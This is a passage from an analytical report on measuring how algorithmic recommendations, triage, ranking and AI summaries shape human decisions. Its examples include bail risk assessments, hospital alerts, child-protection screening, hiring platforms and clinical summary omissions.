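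The law may also have affected the comparison group. Judges might have read the lack of a recommendation as a warning and become harsher with high-risk arrestees, which would inflate the estimate. The lenient-bail rate for high-risk arrestees barely changed, so this probably did not happen to any significant extent.

### The cut-off between 13 and 14

The second comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, uses only cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Arrestees with 13 points received a recommendation of leniency, and those with 14 did not. If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a jump in the judges' decisions there measures the recommendation's influence.

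After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. But the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high" there, and the share of arrestees with a prior felony conviction was about 40% on one side and 60% on the other. People one point apart on a short checklist can differ substantially.

Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old jump from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points (the published figures are rounded). Of arrestees with 14 points, 16% got lenient bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of roughly 40%.

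One complication remains. The law also made it mandatory for judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently ignored before. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing the label for the first time. Albright separates the pieces as follows, where R is the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label, F the effect of the extra felony convictions, and u the share of cases in which judges used the label before the law:

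jump after the law = R + L + F

jump before the law = uL + F

difference = R + (1 − u)L

The lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, gives an estimate of u because the label changes there from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, so u is about 7.9 / 9.9, or 0.80, if judges used labels equally often at both cut-offs. Since F can't be negative (a felony record should not make judges more lenient), L is at most 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1 points. R is then between 4.6 points (6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1) and 6.2 points. Dividing this range by the 16% base gives Albright's main finding, that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

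In absolute terms, this is about five or six more lenient decisions per hundred marginal cases. The range also reflects only the uncertainty about the label. It does not include chance error, which is considerable because the estimate from before the law rests on so few months. (A magazine article, McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives 50% for marginal cases, based on a 2024 version of the study.)

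A simpler check is to look only at people arrested on a misdemeanour with a score of 0, because the "low risk" label gave the judge no new information about them. The share of them given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### How cut-off comparisons go wrong

Cut-off designs fail when people can influence which side of the cut-off a case lands on. If a court employee who favours release can slightly change an answer to lower a score from 14 to 13, the people just below the cut-off will differ from those just above it in ways that aren't recorded in any file.

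The software's own effects can cause a similar problem. Hospitals send alerts when a patient's early-warning score, calculated from vital signs, crosses a threshold. Staff measure the score many times during a stay, so an analyst must pick one value per patient. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines using the highest score, which correctly shows whether an alert was ever sent. But an alert can change later scores. Suppose the threshold is 7 and the alert works. A patient who would have climbed to 10 gets treatment, peaks at 7, and is grouped with patients who would have peaked at 7 anyway. The group at or just above the threshold then contains sicker people than the group just below it, so an effective alert may appear to have no effect.

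Many recommendations also fail to reach the person deciding. If staff open only 60% of alerts, a 6-point jump in treatment at the threshold corresponds to a 10-point effect among patients whose alerts were opened, assuming unopened alerts had no effect. This adjustment is a version of what *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls a "fuzzy" design, used for systems that inform decisions without determining them. The paper also warns that analysts may need a special effort to collect past risk scores, and that caseworkers often act on information missing from the administrative data.

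Even a sound estimate applies only near the cut-off, and moving the cut-off can change it. Raji and Liu tried several cut-offs in their simulations with the Dane County data. At the lowest, where the tool recommended detention most often, the measured effect on decisions was larger, though their accuracy barely changed. This result, too, depends on how they modeled the judges.

Clerical mistakes can provide a comparison when there is no cut-off. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when officials miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines, the mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed. An arithmetic mistake has nothing to do with the facts of the crime, so shared evidence can't easily explain the effect.

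### Why a recommendation matters when the prediction is old news

Most Kentucky judges already used the risk level, so the recommendation told them little about the arrestee. Albright's explanation is that it changed what a mistake would cost them. In the model, a judge sets money bail when

(chance of misconduct if released) × (blame for it) > (chance that money bail keeps the person in jail) × (cost of jailing them)

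The judge bears both penalties, mainly as damage to reputation. Suppose the right-hand side is 2 units and the blame for a bad release is 10 units. The judge then sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 20%. If a lenient recommendation reduces the blame to 8 units, the threshold rises to 25%, and arrestees between 20% and 25% get lenient bail even though nobody has revised their estimated risk. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

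The model predicts more leniency at every score that received the new recommendation and no change elsewhere, which matches the data. If recommendations only conveyed predictions, nothing should have changed. But other explanations also fit the data. This recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought judges should respect the legislature's wishes. A software vendor's suggestion would not have the same authority. Overriding the recommendation also took a little effort, since the judge had to give a reason.

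*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides more direct evidence about blame. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. An approaching election makes a release that goes wrong more damaging to a judge, but it doesn't improve the algorithm's information. But the election might also make judges harsher in general, and harsher judges will agree more often with recommendations to detain.

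*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) extends the idea to tools that show only a score. A doctor may treat a high-risk score as an implicit recommendation to test and expect a penalty for ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that this penalty grows as the score makes the chosen action look less justified, and they show that people then follow the score too closely. If they are right, people may still treat a score as a recommendation after the words "recommended action" are removed from the screen.

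The influence Albright measured is largely that of a policy choice by legislators, who could have set a different cut-off for the same checklist. About 90% of Kentucky cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied to scores below 4, not below 14.

### Override rates, time spent and edits

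When there is no natural experiment to study, auditors often use the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Even a 96% override rate does not necessarily mean that the alerts had almost no influence.

Override rates can mislead, as Kentucky's bail law shows. If lenient bail rose by 15 points from 31%, judges gave it in about 46% of low- and moderate-risk cases after the law. They must have overridden more than half of the recommendations, and an auditor with only the override log might have called the law a failure, although it had raised lenient decisions by half. The agreement rate, which is 100% minus the override rate, would also mislead, because about two-thirds of the accepted recommendations (31 of every 46) matched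 what judges would have done anyway.

A rejected recommendation can still influence what a person does. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug interaction may order an extra blood test because of it, but the override log will record only the dismissal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Calculating that figure requires the predictions people made before seeing the advice, which override logs don't contain.

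*Learning from Disagreement* argues that overrides are valuable evidence of clinicians' preferences, because the clinician has weighed a recommendation against knowledge of the patient and chosen differently. That may be true of a considered override, but a log does not show whether an override was considered or reflexive. An override also does not show that the person knew better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

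Time spent on a case is also ambiguous. A ten-second approval may mean that the reviewer trusted the software blindly, or that the case was easy. A long review may not be independent either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents on programming tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs, which would have looked like careful oversight in a log, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

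Counting edits to an AI draft has similar problems. A caseworker can rewrite half the words and keep the draft's conclusion, or reverse the conclusion by inserting "not". An unedited draft may also match what the caseworker would have written without the AI.

### A responsibility score based on entropy

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a more formal way to use records of this kind. Their measure is built on entropy, which expresses how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a judge who makes the same decision every time has an entropy of 0. A judge who chooses signature bonds three times in four is in between, at 0.81 bits. The formula is

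H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the share of cases that end in decision x. For a human action X and an AI classification Y, the human's share of responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X), with H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the human's action X and the AI's output Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. The share is 0 if the output fully determines the human's action and 1 if it doesn't help predict the action. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would score 1, so a high score doesn't indicate good judgement.

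Their follow-up, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), misprints the second formula by subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y). Anyone who copies that version can get shares above 1.

The first study models an operator who works with an automated weapon system and has the final say on whether to fire. It uses signal detection theory to calculate how much an ideally rational operator should depend on the machine. When the machine distinguishes targets from non-targets more than twice as well as the operator does, the operator's share falls below 20%. The share is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only veto it, because the operator relies on the same information either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes much to the outcome.

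The experimenters tested the predictions on 60 students playing factory inspectors. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green light. The experimenters varied how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so that a student could be right without help about 69% or 87% of the time. The lights had the same two levels of accuracy.

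| Student's accuracy | Light's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

A second experiment gave 30 less accurate students two lights that were equally good at telling items apart. One was set to avoid missing defects even if that meant many false alarms, so it flagged 80% of the items when only 40% were defective. With this light, the predicted share was 73% and the measured share was 85%. With the ordinary light, the predicted share was again 12% and the measured share was 43%.

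Across the six conditions, predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.98, but a high correlation can hide consistent overshooting. In the two conditions where the human should have contributed least, the students' share was more than three times the prediction. These conditions are the closest to a person supervising a far superior AI. Douer and Meyer say such a person's contribution will almost inevitably be small, but their students kept a large share and made worse decisions than if they had simply obeyed the light.

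### Testing the score on the bail counts

In the Dane County hearings without the printout, the tool could not directly influence the judge, so a measure of the judge's causal share should equal 1. Douer and Meyer's experiments did not include this test.

The calculation uses only the four counts from each half of the trial. Without the printout, the four combinations of decision and recommendation made up 54.1%, 20.7%, 9.4% and 15.8% of the cases. They contribute 0.480, 0.470, 0.321 and 0.421 bits to the joint entropy, which add up to 1.692 bits. The other rows come from the same formula.

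| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| H(X), judge's decision | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| H(Y), tool's recommendation | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| H(X,Y), both together | 1.692 | 1.621 |
| H(X\|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) | 0.745 | 0.684 |
| Judge's share, H(X\|Y) / H(X) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

(The misprinted formula would give 1.08 for the first column.)

An auditor with only the second column would assign the tool about 17% of the responsibility. The same calculation gives about 9% for hearings where the judge never saw the tool's printout, because the judge and the tool relied on much the same criminal records. Only the difference of 8 points, with a standard error of about 3, reflects the printout, so roughly half of the tool's score comes from shared evidence.

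Douer and Meyer state their assumptions. Their weapon example assumes that the human and the machine acquire uncorrelated information about any target, as when one relies on an optical signature and the other on an electromagnetic one. A bail judge and a formula that both use the arrestee's record violate this assumption. Douer and Meyer also assume that the system is stable over time, but the Dane County commissioner said he got better at guessing what a missing printout would have shown. They describe the score as the human's *unique* contribution, which is a defensible name for the part of the decisions that the AI output does not predict, but it is a mistake to attribute everything else to the machine.

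The problem would remain even if the sources of information were separate. Take a student and a light from the first experiment, each right 87% of the time, with independent errors. If the student never looked at the light, the two would still usually agree, because both would usually be right. The formula would then give the student a share of about 77% instead of 100%. The 60% share measured in that condition should be compared with 77%, which makes the light's influence look much smaller than the remaining 40%.

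## Triage and ranking: influence through what the human sees, and when

Triage and ranking software influences a decision before the person opens the case, by affecting which cases they open and when. A bail judge, by contrast, opens the arrestee's case with or without a risk assessment printout. Triage also sets a cut-off, and people see the cases below it late or never.

Override rates don't measure the influence of triage, because people don't override decisions on cases they never opened. Suppose software forwards 100 of 1,000 applications to a recruiter, who rejects 70 of them. The override rate is 70%, which makes the recruiter look very independent. But the software settled the outcome for the other 900 applicants, and the log contains no human decision on any of them.

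### Auditing the applications nobody opened

When a triage system screens out an application, the missing decision is the one a recruiter would have made after reading the file. The file still exists, so an auditor can have someone read it, whereas the Dane County researchers could never recover the missing decision in a particular hearing.

Reading all 900 would defeat the purpose of the software, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. Suppose the auditor randomly draws 200 of the rejected applications, removes the software's scores, and gives them to reviewers who do the same job as the recruiter. The reviewers accept 8 of the 200, or 4%. At that rate, the company would have accepted about 36 of the 900 applicants if somebody had read their applications. The 95% interval is wide, about 18 to 69, because the estimate is based on only eight acceptances.

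The recruiter accepted 30 of the forwarded applications, so the full pool contained about 66 acceptable applicants. The software forwarded fewer than half of them, which the 70% override rate does not show.

Reviewers must not know which applications the software rejected, because some would defer to the software and others would look for its mistakes. The auditor can hide which ones were rejected by mixing in forwarded applications. Adding about 22 to the 200 rejected applications preserves the original proportion of one forwarded application in ten. If half the pile were forwarded applications, the rejected ones would face much stronger competition than in the original pool.

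Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when few applications are acceptable. If they wrongly accept 2% of unsuitable applicants, about 17 of the 36 apparent misses are reviewer errors. A second blind review of everyone they accepted would remove many of these errors. Reviewers can do the same kind of review on a single applicant's file, which could matter in a lawsuit such as *Mobley v. Workday*, over hiring software that allegedly screened people out unlawfully.

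The figure of 36 assumes a baseline in which someone reads every application and the company can accept everyone who meets its standard. Other baselines give different answers:

- **Everyone read, but only 30 interview places.** If the company chose at random among the 66 acceptable applicants, about 16 of the 30 places would go to people the software screened out. The software would then have changed who got an interview, but not how many people did.
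- **Only the first 100 applications read.** If the order of arrival had nothing to do with quality, these would include about 7 acceptable applicants. The software found 30, so on this baseline its main effect was to bring good applicants to the recruiter's attention.

Outcome data can supplement a second opinion if the records cover people on both sides of the cut-off. Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate in *Better Together?* that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. An agency that followed up only the families it had investigated would miss these cases.

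### Alerts, queues and delay

Triage can change what a person decides about a case, how long the case waits, or both. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) measured both effects at Copenhagen's emergency call centre. A machine learning model analysed calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or suppressed it. The baseline was therefore a similar call in which the model had detected an arrest but the dispatcher saw no alert.

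Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But the alerts barely changed what dispatchers did. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers began CPR instructions in 65% of the calls with an alert and 62% of those without.

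A modest benefit is still possible, since the counts of recognised arrests are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

The alerts could add little, because dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the model flagged, and without an alert they did so only about 22 seconds later than the model. They also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% of flagged calls did not involve a confirmed cardiac arrest. Obeying every alert in both groups would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests, but also to send 1,519 extra full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest.

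An alert works only if the person acts on it, whereas reordering a list changes what they see next without any effort on their part. The trade publication Health Imaging reported on a Dallas medical centre that used AI to flag head scans with possible bleeding. Pop-up notifications had no effect on waiting times, but moving flagged scans up the list reduced the wait from 15.75 minutes to 12.01. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, which found that software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for passive notifications.

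Reporting flagged scans sooner usually delays the others. Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. Moving the last one to the front saves that patient 54 minutes and delays each of the other nine by six minutes, so the average wait is unchanged. The reordering may be well worthwhile if the flagged patient has a bleed in the brain, but a patient whose bleed the AI missed will wait longer than they would have without the AI.

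Saving time at one step may not speed up the whole process. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI flagged suspected abnormalities in the worklist so that staff could report those X-rays immediately. Staff could see the AI's markings on the images every day, so the trial separates the effect of prioritisation from that of the markings.

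| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests and appointments quickly. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis was 32 days instead of 63.

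The trial is strong evidence against a large benefit from reordering alone, but it could not have detected a small one. A saving of 13 hours is only about 1% of a 46-day wait, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 10 days. The 95% interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer.

The 13 hours may be more than a hospital would gain by prioritising every day. Reports typically took more than a day, so X-rays from days with and without prioritisation could be waiting at the same time. Moving a flagged X-ray to the front could then delay one from a day without prioritisation, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

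Expert reviewers also checked most of the X-rays on which the AI and the hospital's report disagreed. This is a sensible use of their time, but it leaves out the X-rays that both called normal. Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, 33 were in that group. Their median time to diagnosis was 177 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had called abnormal. Auditing the X-rays that both called normal would require a random sample, like the one for rejected job applications.

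Some studies can't attribute time savings to triage. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) compares an unassisted session, in which radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival, with a session in which AI both sorted the list and drafted the reports. The study measures waiting time and writing time separately, but this does not fully separate the effects of sorting and drafting. A radiologist who finishes one report sooner also opens the next X-ray sooner, so AI drafting can shorten waits even if the sorting has no effect.

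### Changing who gets investigated, but not how many

In child protection, triage is itself the human decision. Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning and choose about 30% of reported families to investigate. Some of the others get a visit or an offer of voluntary services, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

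For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not account for the new allegation. For the remaining families, the team could look up nearly all the same information but had no score. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

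A family that was reported again stayed in its original group. Many families are reported more than once. If the researchers had randomized each report separately, families with many reports would have been more likely to receive a score at least once, and the group without scores would no longer have been a clean baseline.

Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation, and teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. But individual decisions did change, as in Dane County. Teams with access to the score shifted their investigations toward children at greater risk of harm and away from children in better health. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score.

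The score improved decisions even though people didn't follow it. Notes from the meetings suggest that it changed what the teams talked about. Grimon and Mills think it saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. The gains were largest for complicated reports, which is consistent with this explanation. The benefit came from different decisions rather than faster ones, since the teams usually met on the next weekday morning with or without a score.

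The evidence that children were safer is encouraging but not overwhelming. The main measure, an index of harm that combines six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index. Using the score probably had a larger effect than having access to it, since teams wrote it down in only about 73% of the cases where they could have seen it. The same pool of workers also handled families without scores, so, as with the Dane County commissioner, what they learned from the tool could make the trial understate the tool's influence further.

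### Measuring a position effect

A position effect is the change in an item's chance of being chosen when only its place in a list changes. It is hard to measure from ordinary logs because ranking software is designed to put the best items first, so people may choose the top result for its position, its quality, or both.

One way to isolate the effect of position is to show some users the list in random order. Over many searches, the average quality of the items is then the same in every position, so any difference in how often people choose items in different positions is due to position. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) explains why Thumbtack, a marketplace for services such as plumbing and house cleaning, decided against this. Random lists are worse for customers. They might also change the behaviour the experiment is meant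 to measure, because customers who notice that the order makes no sense may stop relying on it.

Thumbtack instead swapped two neighbouring results and left the rest of the list unchanged. The invented figures below show how this works, using the share of customers who contact a professional.

| | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Professional whom the software ranks first | 12.0% | 7.2% |
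| Professional whom the software ranks second | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Without swaps, the company would have only the 12.0% and the 6.0%, and would conclude that second place gets half as many contacts as first. With swaps, it can add up each column:

position effect = (7.2 + 6.0) / (12.0 + 10.0) = 0.60

Being listed second reduces a professional's chances by 40%. The logs show a 50% difference because the professional listed first is also a better match. Both columns include the same two professionals with equal weight, so differences in their quality cancel out, even if the company rarely swaps them.

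To compare positions further apart, Demsyn-Jones multiplies the ratios. If second place gets 0.60 times as many contacts as first, and third gets 0.70 times as many as second, then third gets 0.42 times as many as first. This assumes that a position multiplies everyone's chances by the same factor, which may be wrong if, for example, a top position helps an unknown business more than a famous one. Swaps between neighbours also provide little evidence about the effect of moving from 80th place to first.

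In Thumbtack's experiment, position effects fell steeply over the first few places and then flattened out. They were much smaller than the company's earlier estimates from non-randomised data. The share of visitors who contacted at least one professional was only about 0.5% lower in the half of searches assigned to the experiment, a difference that could be due to chance.

A company that trains its ranking software on raw contact rates will credit professionals at the top for contacts they got because of their position, which helps keep them there. The position effect can therefore influence later rankings as well as the current customer's choice.

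Position effects also depend on the task. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, 2025) asked 142 online workers to choose candidates for ten jobs from lists of 10 or 20 profiles. If neither position nor quality had mattered, half of the choices would have come from the bottom half of the list.

| Condition | Choices from the bottom half |
|---|---|
| Jobs where candidates differ a lot / a little in suitability | 18% / 31% |
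| Full profile needs a click / is already visible | 22% / 27% |
| 20 candidates / 10 candidates | 23% / 26% |
| Choose one / choose three | 23% / 26% |
| Told that an AI selected the list / not told | 24% / 25% |

Fabris and colleagues treat a low share as a sign of position bias, but in the first row it may reflect good judgement. The lists were ordered at least partly by suitability, so when candidates differed a lot, those in the bottom half were weaker. The effect of hiding profile details is better evidence of a position effect, because needing an extra click to see those details does not make a candidate less suitable. Telling people that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference, so deference to AI probably wasn't the main reason they favoured the top of the list.

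As a more direct test, the researchers also showed the same candidates in orders that favoured either European or non-European candidates. When the order favoured Europeans, non-Europeans were 22% less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist. When it favoured non-Europeans, the gap was only 1%. Since the candidates were the same, the order must have caused the difference between the two gaps.

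The two orders gave opposite groups the same advantage in visibility, but their effects were not symmetrical. The order favouring non-Europeans roughly eliminated their disadvantage without giving them an advantage. A top position can get a profile read, but other things still affect what the reader thinks of it. The percentages describe online workers, not professionals. Fabris and colleagues also conducted qualitative interviews with 12 recruiters.

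### When one applicant moves up, others move down

Moving an applicant to the top of a list pushes others down. This interference between cases can make an effect look larger than it is, even in a randomised experiment.

Suppose 100 employers each choose between two equally good applicants. Without any labels, each applicant has a 50% chance. The software then marks one applicant in each pair, at random, as "recommended", and 60 employers hire that applicant. The gap between labelled and unlabelled applicants is 20 percentage points, but the label raised an applicant's chances by only 10. The other 10 points come from the unlabelled applicants, whose chances fell from 50% to 40%. The employers still made 100 hires, and if the software labelled everybody, each applicant's chance would go back to 50%.

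Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2026), in *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking*, describe the same problem in hotel searches. If a website discounts one hotel, some customers who would have booked another switch to it, and the hotel without a discount looks worse than it would have if there had been no discounts. They propose measuring what would happen if the change applied to every item:

global effect = (average outcome with every item changed) / (average outcome with no item changed) − 1

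In the hiring example, this is 50/50 − 1, or zero.

The simplest way to avoid mixing changed and unchanged items is to randomise whole lists, so that an employer sees either all of the new features or none. Habibi and colleagues consider cases where this is unacceptable, such as tests that would show customers different prices for the same hotel room. Their design changes the price of some hotels for everyone, then puts those hotels at the top of the list for one random group of customers and at the bottom for another. Customers pay more attention to the top, so the first group gets more exposure to the new prices even though everyone can find the same hotels at the same prices. The design worked better than standard ones in simulations based on Expedia searches, but the simulations do not show how well it would work on a live website.

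Job platforms can randomise by employer. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) did so in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, on a large remote-work platform with 106,788 employers and about 3.7 million applications. Workers could bid to "boost" an application into one of the top three places on an employer's list. The experiment separates the effect of position from the quality of the applicants who get it, which makes it useful here even though the boosts came from workers' bids rather than an AI's assessment.

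Workers did not know which version of the list an employer would see. Some employers saw boosted applications at the top with a "Highly Interested" label, some saw them at the top without the label, and a placebo group saw the platform's usual algorithmic order, ignoring any boosts. Comparing the groups let Filippas and colleagues separate three reasons why boosted applications might do better.

| Effect | Comparison | Change in chance of being hired |
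|---|---|---|
| Selection | Boosted versus other applications, when employers can't see the boost | +101% |
| Ranking | Top position without a label versus the usual order | +32.5% |
| Signalling | Adding the label to the top position | +8.3% |
| Ranking and signalling together | Top position with a label versus the usual order | +40.8% |

The selection effect was the largest. Workers who boosted an application were about twice as likely to get the job even when the boost did nothing, because they were stronger candidates, better suited to the job, or had put more effort into applying. (The baseline for that row is an ordinary application. For the other rows, it is a boosted application whose boost the employer could not see.) Someone with records only from employers who saw the boosts and labels would find that boosted applications were three times as likely to succeed, and might attribute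 the whole difference to the top position.

Even the 40.8% includes other applicants' losses. It measures how much further boosted applications pulled ahead of the rest, like the 20-point gap in the example with labels. The simplest version of Filippas and colleagues' analysis allows the two parts to be separated. The hiring rate for boosted applications was 3.02% in the placebo group and 3.93% with the boosts and labels visible, a gain of 30%. The rate for other applications fell from 1.50% to 1.29%. (In this version, the combined figure is 37% instead of 40.8%.)

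Boosting affected who got the work but did not detectably change the total number of hires. Most of the influence came when employers decided whom to consider. Boosting raised the chance of an interview by 28.7%, but had no detectable effect on who was hired among those interviewed. Employers' ratings of the workers they hired did not differ detectably either.

Recommendations do not always take opportunities from other applicants. Horton (2012) studied a trial on oDesk, another platform for remote work, in *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking*. After posting a job, new employers in the treatment group saw a pop-up with about six candidates they could invite to apply. An algorithm had chosen these candidates for their skills, record and availability. New employers in the control group saw no recommendations but could still search for people and invite them.

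Recommendations raised the fill rate for technical jobs by nearly 17% but had no effect on non-technical jobs. Without recommendations, technical jobs attracted fewer applicants, and Horton estimates that those applicants also took more effort to assess, so help finding candidates was probably more useful for these jobs.

For technical jobs, the recommendations also led employers to hire more people who had applied without an invitation. Horton found that employers with recommendations examined all their applicants more thoroughly, including those the algorithm had not suggested. Counting only the recommended candidates who were hired would therefore have understated the algorithm's influence. Unlike a boost, which reorders a list of existing applicants, these recommendations brought in new applicants and gave employers more reason to look through the list.

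## Summaries and AI-gathered information: influence through what the human knows

Triage software affects which files a person opens, while summarising software affects what the person learns from them. If a summary contains no score or recommendation, an auditor can't calculate an agreement rate or an override rate. The summary can still change a decision by omitting a fact, emphasising one part of the file, describing the facts in harsher or kinder words, or including something the software invented. People who read the summary instead of the file are unlikely to notice any of this.

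Omissions are common in AI summaries. In a Stanford study reported by TechTarget, a trade publication, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries. They noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, though they rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. But readers can report only the omissions they notice. *OmitEHR* (2026) tests software that searches patients' records for facts missing from AI summaries of their hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each of 25 summaries, and in 24 of them (96%) they agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission. The gap between 25% and 96% suggests that casual reading misses a lot, but it can't show how much, because the studies used different summaries and standards. What counts as an omission is also partly a matter of opinion. At least one clinician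 considered 141 of the suggestions meaningful, but both agreed on only 71.

Readers also miss hallucinations, even with the source in front of them. In a preliminary test in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the source texts and removed or rewrote only 47% of the hallucinated sentences on their own, and 56% with help from the checking software being tested.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how summaries differed from their sources in emphasis and wording. Four language models, all small or old by current standards, summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 21.86% of summaries were classified differently from their sources, and 5.94% resembled the first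 third of the source clearly more than the middle third.

Most of the changes in tone were to or from neutral. On average across the published figures, only about 1.5% of summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse.

One example shows how a summary containing only true statements can change a review's tone. A reviewer called a tablet "fun" and "useful", praised it at some length, listed its faults, and returned it. The summary briefly mentioned the good features, then the faults and the return, and the classification went from neutral to negative. Since the reviewer returned the tablet, a shopper might be better off with the more negative version. A change in tone is therefore evidence of possible influence, but not necessarily of a mistake.

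### Three baselines for one file

Suppose a council officer is deciding whether to give a family priority for housing. The (invented) file contains four facts:

- The family must leave its home by 30 June.
- One of the children uses a wheelchair.
- In March, the family refused a flat the council offered.
- The flat was on the third floor of a building with no lift.

The AI summary contains the first three facts but not the fourth. The officer concludes that the family is being choosy and denies them priority. The table compares this decision with what the same officer would have decided after reading something else.

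| What the officer reads | Mentions the missing lift? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The AI summary | No | Deny priority |
| The full file | Yes | Grant priority |
| A caseworker's summary | No | Deny priority |
| A second AI summary of the same file | Yes | Grant priority |

The officer would have decided differently after reading the full file, so the family lost out because the officer read a summary instead. The caseworker's summary would have led to the same decision as the AI summary, so if the council had always relied on caseworkers' summaries, buying the software made no difference to this family. The comparison with the second AI summary measures how far the decision depended on chance variation in the software's output. A council that found many decisions that depended on this variation would have a problem even if its AI summaries were as good as its caseworkers' on average.

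The full-file baseline assumes that the officer would have read the file and noticed the lift, which is easy with four facts but not with fifty pages. Many systems also keep the file available alongside the summary. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which eight physicians answered questions about patients using either the record alone or the record plus an AI summary. The summaries did not save significant time, and some physicians disregarded them after finding minor errors.

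A human-written summary used as a baseline should have the same purpose and length as the AI summary. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gave GPT-4 and clinicians the same instructions to summarise a simulated patient record in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. But the study collected only ratings of the summaries. To measure influence, it would have had to randomly assign each clinician one of the two versions and record their decisions.

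An institution can run a similar test on its own old files by giving some officers the summary and others the full text.

### Changing one phrase at a time

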